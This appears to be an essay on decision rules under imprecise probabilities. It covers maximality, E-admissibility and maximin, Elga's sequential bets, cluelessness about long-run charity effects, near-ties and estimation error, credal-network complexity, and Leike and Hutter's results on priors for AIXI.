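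One advantage of the permissive rules is that the list of permitted actions never gets longer as the credal set shrinks. Maximin usually selects a single action even under complete ignorance, so its output doesn't show how little the agent knows. With a permissive rule, though, the agent still has to choose an action from the list. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) notes that maximality can return every available action, which may not help an agent that has many options or needs a lot of resources to check them. The paper proposes a rule that limits how many actions can be returned. According to *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022), many people favour E-admissibility among the permissive rules. But as the middle row of the table shows, it can leave the agent with the same options as maximality.

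### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that an agent who picks freely among the actions a rule permits can go wrong when choices come in sequence. He imagines that someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. On Bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. On Bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know in advance that both offers are coming, and you won't learn anything about H in between.

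If you take both bets, you gain $5 for certain. You might have good reason to take only one, such as being very confident that H is true. But Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

Suppose your credal set gives H every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. Considered alone, Bet A has a positive expected gain if the probability of H is below 0.6 and a negative one if it is above, so maximality and E-admissibility let you take it or leave it. The same goes for Bet B, whose expected gain changes sign at 0.4. The rules therefore let you refuse Bet A and then Bet B, which leaves you $5 worse off than you could have been. Elga concludes that a rational agent must have precise probabilities.

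Elga originally thought that maximin had the same problem, but withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maximin agent that looks ahead can see that it will take Bet B if and only if it takes Bet A, so it is choosing between a certain $5 and nothing. The drawback, as with Soares's friend, is that maximin can make an agent avoid free information, or even pay to avoid it.

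Looking ahead helps a permissive agent less, because its rule doesn't determine what it will do about Bet B. If the agent expects to refuse Bet B whatever happens, taking Bet A means holding Bet A alone, and the rule permits it to refuse that.

Levi accepted the result, saying that a rational agent has no duty to use the same distribution in both choices. Others question Elga's argument. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga calculates the value of each bet as if the other didn't exist, although the agent's total winnings depend on both. He also shows that at least one rule for credal sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though the most permissive rules still violate it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue similarly that Elga assumes too much about how a rational agent makes a sequence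 of choices.

The simplest solution is to choose among four plans: take both bets, take only A, take only B, or take neither. Taking both is better than taking neither under every distribution, so maximality and E-admissibility forbid taking neither. You may still refuse Bet A, as long as you then take Bet B.

This requires less of a permissive agent than of a maximin agent. Soares's friend can keep to a plan only by accepting a bet that his rule would forbid. The permissive agent only has to choose the right one of two actions that its rule already permits. Elga could object that the refused bet is in the past and has no bearing on whether the next one is worth taking. The refused bet doesn't affect the money still at stake, but an agent that ignores its earlier choices can't tell whether it is about to complete a sequence that it had reason to avoid.

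### Choosing a charity without knowing the long-run effects

The claim that a wide credal set permits nearly everything is easiest to test on choices with very long-term consequences. According to one story, the future priest Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger couldn't have known who the boy would become, and most people can't foresee how their own actions will affect the distant future. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

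Uncertainty about long-term effects sometimes seems harmless. Helping a stranger cross the road may change who is born in a hundred years, but you have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a benefactor, so you can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes this from *complex cluelessness*, where you have real reasons on both sides but no good way to weigh them. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) quotes her as allowing that a "sceptical response" may be correct even in such cases, which is to estimate the long-term effects as best you can and choose whatever has the highest expected value.

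Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers that response naive. He compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation could achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for $757 to $3,197. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. If you only want to do as much good as possible, the nets look far better.

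But Mogensen argues that most of the difference between the two donations lies in their long-term effects. If more children survive, the population may grow, or it may shrink because parents decide to have fewer children. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Any of this could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and so much depends on humanity's survival that a tiny change in that risk could outweigh everything else. He thinks the evidence on these questions is so mixed that your credal set should include at least one distribution under which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, maximality permits you to donate to either.

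The weakest step is the one about how wide the set should be, and Mogensen admits that he can't prove it. He reports a counterexample by James Joyce to one principle that might support it, that your probabilities should cover every chance your evidence leaves open. You toss a coin drawn at random from an urn, and you know only that for every coin with a given bias there is another with the opposite bias. The coin might have almost any bias, yet your probability that it lands heads should be exactly one half. Ignorance about the chances therefore doesn't always justify a wide set, which counts against the stronger half of premise 1. Mogensen relies instead on the intuition that the set should be wide enough to include a distribution that favours Make-A-Wish, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who denies this. The evidence about bed nets seems to lack the symmetry of Joyce's urn, but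 that alone doesn't show that the set has to be so wide.

The choice of rule also matters when there are more than two charities. Suppose that bed nets have lower expected value than Make-A-Wish under some distribution because they are likely to cause harmful population growth. Under that distribution, funding family planning might be better than both. If some such alternative is better than both under every distribution where the nets are worse than Make-A-Wish, then maximality permits Make-A-Wish but E-admissibility doesn't, as with the hedge. Mogensen takes this possibility seriously but doubts that anyone knows of suitable alternatives, since many programmes that looked sensible have had no effect or made things worse.

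Mogensen leans towards maximality, partly because he thinks that E-admissibility rules out Ellsberg's choices. This seems to be a mistake, because each of those choices is between two bets, and the two rules agree whenever there are only two options, as he says later in the paper. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are true.

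Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument further in a series of posts from 2025. He argues that besides being uncertain about the possibilities we know of, we are unaware of many others or understand them only coarsely. He thinks any definite answer to whether an intervention does more good than inaction, counting every sentient being across the cosmos, will depend on an arbitrary choice. His posts also use maximality, so he concludes that such comparisons are indeterminate.

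A reader asked whether this made it indeterminate if torturing his own family and friends would be worse for impartial welfare than the alternative. DiGiovanni said it did, but that conscience and other moral reasons still forbid torture. The reader then asked him to compare a minute of torture with a minute of listening to music, ignoring everything that happens afterwards, and DiGiovanni was very confident that the music was better. So on his view the credal set permits nearly everything when you count all the consequences, but not when you count only the near ones, and it has no bearing on reasons that don't depend on consequences.

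### Whether beliefs have to give guidance

In the 2024 discussion, a critic writing as Kaarel complained that maximality permits basically everything, and counted this lack of guidance against the belief state. DiGiovanni replied that this gets things backwards. On DiGiovanni's view, you should first work out which beliefs your evidence justifies and then accept whatever guidance they give, even if that is very little.

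DiGiovanni's position is easy to sympathise with, since a doctor who has no evidence about which of two drugs works better doesn't gain any by having to prescribe one. But the reply assumes that a credal set represents only what the evidence supports. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from the agent's preferences, and if the set represents only those preferences, it is fair to judge it by how well it guides choice. The dispute therefore depends partly on what the set is meant to represent. Premise 1 of the dilemma uses the evidential reading, so a defender of premise 1 can side with DiGiovanni on this point.

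That still doesn't commit the defender to maximality. You can agree that you shouldn't change your beliefs just because you need guidance, and still think a different rule would give more guidance from the same beliefs.

The reader who asked about torture suggested gathering more evidence. If you can't tell by hand which of two nearly identical stones is heavier, the reader argued, that's a reason to find a better scale, not to call their weights incomparable. DiGiovanni replied that gathering evidence is itself an action, and he is clueless about its consequences too. Research may still be a good idea, but you can't recommend it on the grounds of its total consequences without first solving the problem it was supposed to solve.

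### Grading the case for an action

In 2026, two entries in an essay competition about DiGiovanni's posts criticised maximality. In the first, an agent puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) at between 0.45 and 0.65. The agent can support a pause, oppose it or do nothing, and the entry concludes that maximality permits all three.

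Suppose that supporting a pause is worth 1 if a pause reduces the risk and −1 if it doesn't, that opposing it is worth the reverse, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the probability that a pause reduces the risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65 across the distributions considered, the expected value of support runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and that of opposition from −0.3 to 0.1. Each option beats each of the others under some distribution.

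The entry's complaint that maximality effectively replaces the interval with its two endpoints is right. Expected value changes at a constant rate as the probability changes, so an action that beats another at both ends also beats it everywhere in between. E-admissibility does take the middle into account, since doing nothing ties for best at exactly 0.5 and at no other point. The entry's claim that the agent ends up where it would have been with precisely even odds isn't quite right. If support became more attractive by 0.05, an agent with even odds would prefer it, but under maximality the agent with the interval still wouldn't.

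*Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* contains an earlier version of this complaint, about a forecaster who gives a range from 10% to 40%. The critic thinks the forecaster should have either combined the analysis into one number or said what would make the low or high end right. A reply in the thread points out that this is an objection to imprecise beliefs, whichever decision rule is used with them.

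The second competition entry keeps the imprecise beliefs and changes the rule. Its example is an action that might prevent an enormous amount of torture and at worst adds a nanosecond of it. If even one distribution gives the action a slightly negative expected value, the choice between acting and doing nothing is indeterminate under maximality. A tiny piece of evidence that removes the negative value then produces a full preference for acting. The entry rejects both results as implausible and proposes that one action can be better than another *to a degree*.

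Its simplest version compares an action with doing nothing. If the action's expected advantage runs from a negative number, low, to a positive number, high, then

degree = (high + low) / (high − low).

The degree is 0 if the range is symmetric around zero, and it approaches 1 as the low end approaches zero. For supporting the AI pause, it is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5. The project in the running example has the same range of advantages over the protected null action at ε = 0.5, so its degree is also 0.5. As ε rises, the degree falls, and it reaches 0 at ε = 0.75. An agent who averages evenly over the probabilities stops preferring the project at the same point, because the sign of the degree depends only on the midpoint of the range.

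This is open to an objection Elga had already made to valuing bets by the midpoint of the agent's interval. If a ticket pays $100 when H is true and your probability for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the midpoint rule requires you to value the ticket at exactly $45. Elga argues that evidence too vague to justify an exact probability can hardly justify an exact price. A defender of the entry could reply that the ends of the range are vague, so the degree is vague too, and that other graded rules might not use midpoints.

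One of the competition's judges raised a different problem. Adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. The entry's author replied with an example that gives the expected values of two actions and a background prospect under four distributions at the extremes of the credal set.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
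| First action | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second action | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First action with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Second action with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first action has the higher midpoint when considered alone, but adding the background gives the second action the higher midpoint. The author thinks this may be defensible, because the background changes which distributions are best and worst for the total outcome. The author also notes that such a reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking. Still, it's a serious problem for someone choosing a charity, since most of what will happen in the universe is background that the donation doesn't affect.

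Another commenter rejected grading altogether. On this view, a distribution belongs in the set because the evidence doesn't rule it out, and we can say nothing more about it. We then have no grounds for calling one distribution an outlier or for giving nine more weight than one, so a graded rule has no further information to use. The author found it surprising that we could separate plausible distributions from implausible ones but make no finer distinctions among the plausible ones. If we can make such distinctions, maximality ignores them, but so does the formula for the degree, which uses only the ends of the range.

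DiGiovanni objected that the degrees may themselves be too vague to give any guidance. For example, suppose the direct benefit of a donation for bed nets is 1 under every distribution, while its long-term effects could be worth anything from −1,000,000 to 1,000,000. The total then runs from −999,999 to 1,000,001, and the degree is one in a million. The entry counts this as an advantage, since large uncertainty about the future weakens the case for the nets without eliminating it. But if the true low end is more than 2 below the donor's estimate, the degree becomes negative, and nobody can estimate the long-term effects of a donation that accurately. The graded rule therefore gives the donor a preference only through an epsilon-comparison.

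## When small differences settle the choice

Under maximin, a choice can also depend on a difference too small to measure. This happens in the exposed case of the running example, where a failure of the model ruins every option.

### The project against the hedge

The hedge is then better than doing nothing in both states, so a maximin agent has to choose between the project and the hedge.

| ε | Project (A) | Hedge (G) | Nothing (N) | Maximin picks |
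|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.025 | A |
| 0.97 | 0.024 | 0.0262 | 0.015 | G |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | G |

The project is worth 0.25 more than the hedge if the model holds and 0.01 less if it fails. These differences balance when 0.25(1 − ε) = 0.01ε, which gives ε = 25/26, or about 0.9615. Above this value, maximality permits the hedge and a maximin agent buys it. If the hedge is worth g in state F, the threshold is 0.25/(0.25 + g). Raising g from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the threshold to about 0.926, which reverses the maximin agent's choice for every ε between 0.926 and 0.9615.

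At ε = 1 the project's advantage of 0.25 in M has no influence, and neither would an advantage of 25 or 25,000. *Minimizing Maximin* (Hubin 1980) discusses a similar pattern in Rawls's use of maximin. Under that rule, an option that yields 4, 22 or 36, depending on the state, ranks below one that yields 5, 6 or 8, because its worst outcome is lower.

Rawls also had a rule for ties. If the worst payoffs are equal, the agent compares the second worst, and so on. With that rule, an agent at ε = 1 would choose the project if the hedge were worth exactly 0 in F, since the agent would then compare the values in M. But if the hedge were worth a millionth more than 0, there would be no tie, and the agent would buy the hedge. So the tie-breaker doesn't help with near-ties, which are much more common than exact ones.

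### Small numbers and small gaps

How much the gap between 0.024 and 0.0262 matters depends on the size of the agent's errors, not on the size of the scores. Multiplying every utility in the example by 1,000 changes the scores to 24 and 26.2 but keeps the ranking the same, because multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies every lower expectation by it too. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the ranking either. The agent's errors also grow by a factor of 1,000, so an error of 0.05 becomes an error of 50, and the gap stays the same size relative to the error whatever units are used.

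An agent may not know ε precisely. The project's lead over the hedge is 0.25 − 0.26ε, so an agent that can only place ε between 0.95 and 0.97 doesn't know which option its rule recommends. If the width of the set partly reflects taste, as many economists think, this imprecision may not be an error, because there may be no exact ε to discover. The recommendation then depends on where the agent happened to draw the set's boundary.

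The agent's estimates of the worst-case values in F may also be wrong, again by up to 0.05 in either direction. The hedge's true advantage in F could then be anything from −0.09 to 0.11. At −0.09, the project is better at every ε. At 0.11, the hedge is better once ε exceeds 0.25/0.36, or about 0.694. The agent can therefore choose the project despite these errors when ε is below 0.694, and the choice becomes an epsilon-comparison only above that value. Even with errors five times the size of the gap, the exposed half of the dilemma arises only when the set is very wide.

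Those figures assume that the two errors can point in opposite directions. If the agent is too pessimistic about what happens when its model fails, it underestimates the project and the hedge by the same amount, and the difference of 0.01 may still be accurate. Someone who doesn't know how bad a flood will be can still know that sandbags will help a little. Premise 4 is therefore about errors that affect some actions more than others.

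The list of models can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent has overlooked a state in which its model fails and the seller of the hedge goes bankrupt, leaving the hedge worth −0.01 and the project still worth 0. The hedge's worst-case value is now −0.01, and the project is better at every ε. Adding this one state reverses the choice at ε = 1, however far-fetched the state is.

### Hypotheses that cancel

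Not every disastrous model causes this trouble. Suppose the agent gives an ordinary probability w to a hypothesis of doom and 1 − w to everything else. Let D(a) be the value of action a under the doom hypothesis and V(a) its value otherwise. The difference between the scores of two actions a and b is

(1 − w)(V(a) − V(b)) + w(D(a) − D(b)).

If every action has the same value under doom, whether that value is 0 or −1,000,000, the second term is zero. The first term keeps its sign for any w below 1, so the agent makes the same choice it would make without the doom hypothesis.

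In the exposed case, F cancels between the project and the null action because both are worth 0 under F. The project leads by 0.3(1 − ε), which is positive until ε reaches 1. But F doesn't quite cancel between the project and the hedge. The second term favours the hedge by 0.01ε, which is too little to matter at ε = 0.1, where the first term favours the project by 0.225. As ε approaches 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second term decides the choice.

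The cancellation depends on weighting the hypotheses. If the agent instead judges each action by the lower of its values under the two hypotheses, and doom is worse than anything else that could happen, every action gets the value it has under doom. If those values are all equal, the actions tie and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. Otherwise, even tiny differences between those values determine the choice.

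### The meteor and the goodbyes

This distinction was central to a discussion of infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, August 2020) describes an agent that picks a policy as if a force called "Murphy" will then choose the worst environment the agent's hypothesis allows.

In the comments, one reader described an agent playing a *multi-armed bandit*, a slot machine with several levers whose odds the agent has to learn. A meteor might also come through the ceiling and kill the agent at any time. The reader wanted the agent to ignore the meteor and count only its gambling wins, partly because evaluating every possibility is so much work.

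A defender of the theory answered that the agent would do something like this anyway. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to the bandit working normally and 5% to a hypothesis on which anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, Murphy sends the meteor and the agent dies whatever it does. That hypothesis therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it plays as if the normal game were certain. The same would be true of a meteor that made everything wonderful forever, since all that matters is that the agent's action makes no difference.

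The reader replied that the meteor wouldn't necessarily make all actions equally worthless, because some, such as enjoying yourself or saying "tearful goodbyes", would still have value. A maximin agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would therefore spend much of its time on goodbyes.

The defender agreed, but only for an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor is coming. If the agent assigns ordinary probabilities to a hypothesis that allows the meteor and one that nearly excludes it, the value of the goodbyes is small compared with what the agent would lose in the normal game. The meteor then affects the agent's behaviour only when a precaution requires very little sacrifice, like calling your parents.

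Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two cases are.

| Choice | Normal game | Meteor | Minimum of the two | With 5% on the meteor hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play all evening | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Goodbyes all evening | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.195 |
| Play, with one phone call | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.954 |

Under complete Knightian uncertainty, playing all evening ranks last. If the meteor hypothesis gets a 5% weight, playing all evening ranks far above a whole evening of goodbyes, but just below playing with a break for the call. At that weight the odds are 19 to 1 against the meteor, so the call is worth making if the play it interrupts is worth less than a nineteenth of what the call would be worth if the meteor were coming.

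The reply answers the worry about goodbyes, but it gives the agent a definite probability for the hypothesis on which anything could happen, which premise 1 says the agent can't justify. In the running example, this means setting ε at 0.05 instead of 1. The reply also relies on the leftover differences being small. If a hypothesis allowed vast enough payoffs, they could outweigh its tiny probability, though agents with a single prior face this problem too.

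### Computing a lower expectation

So far the lower expectations have been easy to compute, because the running example has only two states and the worst one is obvious. In a model with many connected variables, finding the minimum can be the hardest part of the problem, and an agent that can't find it exactly has one more source of error.

A *Bayesian network* represents such a model as a diagram with arrows between variables. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. A *credal network* replaces each of these distributions with a set of distributions. To find an action's lower expectation, the agent has to search all the joint distributions compatible with these local sets.

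To see why this is hard, imagine thirty yes-or-no variables with no arrows between them, each with a set that has two extreme distributions. Choosing one extreme for each gives 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. In many networks, good algorithms avoid checking them all, but Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* that the problem can be *NP-hard* even in a tree, where each variable depends directly on at most one other. Nobody knows a fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. A later paper by the same group, *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*, shows that the problem can be NP-hard in a tree even if every variable but one has only two values. *CREPO* (2021) notes that simple diagrams make calculations tractable in Bayesian networks, but not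 in credal networks.

When the diagram can have any shape, inference is hard in both kinds of network, but harder in credal networks. Cozman and Mauá's *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks* compares how hard it is to decide whether a probability exceeds a threshold. This is as hard as any problem in the complexity class PP for a Bayesian network, and as hard as any problem in NP^PP for a credal network. Roughly, you have to guess which distribution to take from each local set, and checking a guess means solving the Bayesian problem.

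These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't prove that an agent's actual problem is hard. An approximation may also be enough. *Updating Credal Networks is Approximable in Polynomial Time* presents a method that gets within any chosen factor of the right answer when the network is not too densely connected and each variable has a limited number of values. Its running time grows with the network's size and the inverse of the permitted error.

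The agent needs a more accurate approximation when the options nearly tie. At ε = 0.97, the scores of the project and the hedge differ by about 9%, but at ε = 0.96 they are 0.0320 and 0.0316, which differ by a little over 1%. To tell them apart at ε = 0.96, the agent needs an approximation about seven times as accurate, which takes more computing time. The closer the scores are, the more time this takes, and no approximation can establish an exact tie.

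Faster approximations can be too imprecise to rank nearly equal actions. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) tests one that gives safe bounds for variables arranged in a chain. Outside special settings, it often produces intervals too wide to be practical. The lower bounds of these intervals are too low, and if the size of the error differs between actions, nearly equal actions can be ranked in the wrong order.

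### Models at the edge of the set

Even with unlimited computing power, the agent would have to decide which distributions belong in the set. Mauá and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no variables. The agent thinks that each is "no" with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and that the two are unrelated. The problem is to find the lowest probability that they have the same value.

The answer depends on what "nothing to do with the other" means. *Strong independence* requires the variables to be independent under each of the extreme distributions that generate the set, which gives an answer of 1/2. *Epistemic irrelevance* requires only that learning one variable leaves the agent's range for the other unchanged. This allows some distributions under which the variables are slightly correlated, and the answer falls to 5/11, or about 0.455. The difference of 0.045 is more than four times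 the hedge's advantage in the running example, and it comes from a definition that few people would think to question.

Learning from data can make the boundary matter much more, an effect researchers call *brittleness*. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) computes the highest and lowest conclusions that a set of priors allows when the agent's model is close to the truth but not exactly right. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), two priors can agree on many features and still lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. The range of conclusions can even grow as the agent collects more data or measures more precisely. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) summarises a related result, in which arbitrarily small changes to the model of how the data arise allow every conclusion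 that the prior didn't already exclude.

The running example can show how this happens. Suppose the agent starts with ε = 0.01, so it is hardly cautious at all. It then makes some very detailed measurements, to which its working model gives a probability of 0.0001. This isn't a sign that the model is wrong, since any exact set of detailed measurements is improbable in advance. But the set also contains a distribution that gives weight 0.01 to the model's failure, in a way that made exactly these measurements certain. After the measurements, that distribution gives failure a probability of

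0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99.

The agent now buys the hedge, because 0.99 is above 25/26. With cruder measurements, it would have gone ahead with the project. This is a much larger version of the earlier effect, where a favourable test made the agent slightly more worried about its model.

The distribution that causes the problem looks contrived, as if written after seeing the data. It counts as close to the working model only because closeness here means assigning nearly the same probabilities to data in general, which still allows the two to differ enormously in how probable they make the data the agent actually got. If the agent rules out any failure that makes the actual data more than twice as probable as the working model does, the highest probability of failure is only about 2%. That restriction would remove the problem, but the agent has to justify it, and a stricter or looser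 one would again change the lower expectations.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

Even if the agent's estimates are right on average, choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) point out in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the agent is likely to have overestimated that option. The agent should therefore expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

A simple example quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse* has three options, each with a true value of 0. The agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so an agent who chooses the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

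If some options really are better than others, the agent has a better chance of finding the best one. In a correction to the original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for different gaps between the true values, measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
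| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

(The original paper had made the disappointment look much smaller, at 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

If the errors in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.01 is 0.2 standard deviations. With three options spaced that far apart, the agent picks the best one 42% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. When the agent compares only the project and the hedge in state F, it ranks them correctly about 56% of the time. So premise 4, that such a ranking is little better than chance, is true at least when the errors are independent.

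Maximin adds a bias in the opposite direction, because the agent first takes the lowest of several noisy estimates for each action. Suppose two actions are worth 0 under every model, but the agent has evaluated one under three models and the other under only one. With the same errors as in Smith and Winkler's example, the first action gets a worst-case score of −0.85 on average, and the second gets 0. The agent will tend to choose the action it has examined less. Someone who lists the ways a project could go wrong may prefer an alternative only because nobody has listed its risks.

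Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post looking back at the paper, identifies the method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In a simple version, the agent pulls each estimate towards the average value it would expect of such options, and pulls less reliable estimates harder.

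This corrects for the disappointment, but it may not change the choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent pulls them towards the same average, they keep their order, and the hedge stays just ahead of the project or just behind it. The adjustment changes the ranking only if the agent knows that some estimates are more reliable than others, or has different expectations for different kinds of option. The adjustment also requires a prior for the true values, and an agent that could supply one for what happens when its model fails would have less reason to use maximin.

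### Whether these mistakes are cheap

If two options are nearly equal, it seems to matter little which the agent picks. A shopper who can't tell which of two similar apples is heavier loses almost nothing by choosing the lighter one. On this view, epsilon-comparisons are common and harmless, and the agent should toss a coin.

That's correct by maximin's own standard. At ε = 0.97, an agent that chooses the project over the hedge gives up 0.0022 of lower expectation. But the two options are dissimilar, and their lower expectations are similar because the rule gives so little weight to the state in which they differ.

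- If the agent buys the hedge and the model holds, it has lost 0.25.
- If the agent chooses the project and the model fails, it has lost 0.01.

One mistake therefore loses 25 times as much as the other. An agent that faces the same choice a hundred times and always buys the hedge loses 25 if its model holds throughout and saves 1 if the model fails throughout. The reply works for options that are close in every state. Two hedges worth 0.55 and 0.54 if the model holds, and about 0.01 each if it fails, are close in this way, like the two apples.

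Hubin describes a principle that favours the project. An option is *quasi-dominant* if it is at least roughly as good as its rivals in every state and vastly better in at least one. He thinks we all accept that an agent should choose such an option, because the agent has little to lose and possibly much to gain. Hubin argues that Rawls's own case for maximin relies on this idea, since an agent that cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum gives up almost nothing by playing safe. In the exposed case, the same reasoning counts against maximin, because the hedge gains almost nothing in F and gives up a lot in M.

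The principle isn't precise. "Roughly as good" doesn't carry over along a chain, since each option can be roughly as good as the one before while the last is clearly worse than the first. Hubin also requires the agent to have reason to believe that the states in which a quasi-dominant option does better have a non-negligible probability, because the option can do slightly worse in other states.

At ε = 0.97, every distribution in the agent's set gives M a probability of at least 3%. If 3% is enough, the project is the sensible choice, although its lower expectation is slightly worse. At ε = 1, the set includes a distribution that gives M zero probability and another that makes M certain, so the agent can't claim that the condition holds or that it fails. Maximin still selects the hedge, because its lower expectation is 0.01 higher.

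## Whether a single prior avoids the problem

If the agent rejects premise 1, adopts one prior and maximises expected utility, no single model can rule out an action on its own, because each model is weighted by its probability. But the agent can still do nothing forever, and its choices can still depend on differences it cannot measure.

### Why have a prior at all

The main argument for a single prior comes from *complete-class theorems*, the first of which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. An option is *dominated* if some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and options, and the agent can choose between options at random, then every undominated option maximises expected utility under some prior. So a choice that doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior is dominated.

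The protected case of the running example shows why. Each option can be plotted as a point, with its value if the model holds on the horizontal axis and its value if the model fails on the vertical axis. The project is at (0.8, 0), the null action at (0.5, 0.5) and the hedge at (0.55, 0.01). The agent can reach any point on the line between the project and the null action by tossing a suitably biased coin. No available option lies above that line, and its slope corresponds to the prior under which the project and the null action tie, which gives a probability of 0.375 that the model fails. The hedge lies well below the line, so E-admissibility forbids it.

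This argument finds a prior that fits the agent's choice, but doesn't require the agent to have a prior before choosing. At ε = 0.5, a maximin agent stays at home, as would an expected utility maximiser that thought the model had an even chance of failing, so the maximin agent's choice is consistent with the theorem. Soares's friend can also avoid a dominated choice by treating his two bets as one plan.

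The theorem also doesn't determine which prior to adopt. In the exposed case, the project is best if the probability of failure is below 25/26, and the hedge is best above that. Neither option is dominated, so the theorem doesn't help an agent that can't decide between them.

Avoiding dominated options rules out even less when the agent treats more models as possible. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that it rules out nothing for an agent that might be in any environment a computer could simulate. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. If a rival policy acts differently at some point, there is a possible environment where the first policy's action at that point brings the highest reward forever and any other action brings zero reward forever. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the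 first policy. Every policy is therefore undominated, including the policy of never doing anything.

### The Solomonoff prior

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff made the best-known attempt to single out one prior. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the agent's observations, and gave a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. The prior covers every pattern that a computer could produce, so the agent doesn't have to list the hypotheses itself.

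But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. In a language with a single command for ten zeros followed by endless ones, the second program would be shorter. The theory replaces the language with a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and each such machine has a different Solomonoff prior.

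The choice of universal machine has a limited effect on prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for a pattern by at most a constant. This also changes the number of mistakes an agent makes in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant.

An agent that acts has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI puts a prior like Solomonoff's over all computable environments and follows the policy with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to rewards in the distant future. They show that an unlucky choice of machine can ruin AIXI's behaviour.

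### A prior under which actions don't matter

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a key, flips the agent's action wherever the key contains a 1, and runs the rest of the program on the altered actions. All the keys are equally long, so they have equal weight, and every sequence of altered actions is equally probable whatever the agent does.

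For example, with one step, a program might give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. Half the weight is on a key that swaps the two actions, so the agent expects ½ from either. The same holds for any m and any program, so every policy is optimal. The agent's single prior lets it rank all its options, but it ranks them equally and has no reason to choose one over another.

The tie depends on the keys having exactly equal weight. If the key that leaves the action alone had a weight of 0.500001, action 1 would be worth 0.500001 and action 0 0.499999. An agent with no grounds for that sixth decimal place would be making an epsilon-comparison.

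Leike and Hutter themselves call this machine unnatural. All of its programs are longer than m bits, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than the designer expected, its later actions matter again.

### The dogmatic prior

Their second construction is more troubling, because it can make an agent follow almost any policy. Let a *universal mixture* be a weighted average of all computable environments, with positive weight on each. The value of a policy is a discounted average of its expected future rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. The theorem is as follows.

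For any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's action is the only optimal one after every history that is consistent with π and at which π's value under ξ exceeds ε.

Here ε is a level of reward, not the ε of the running example.

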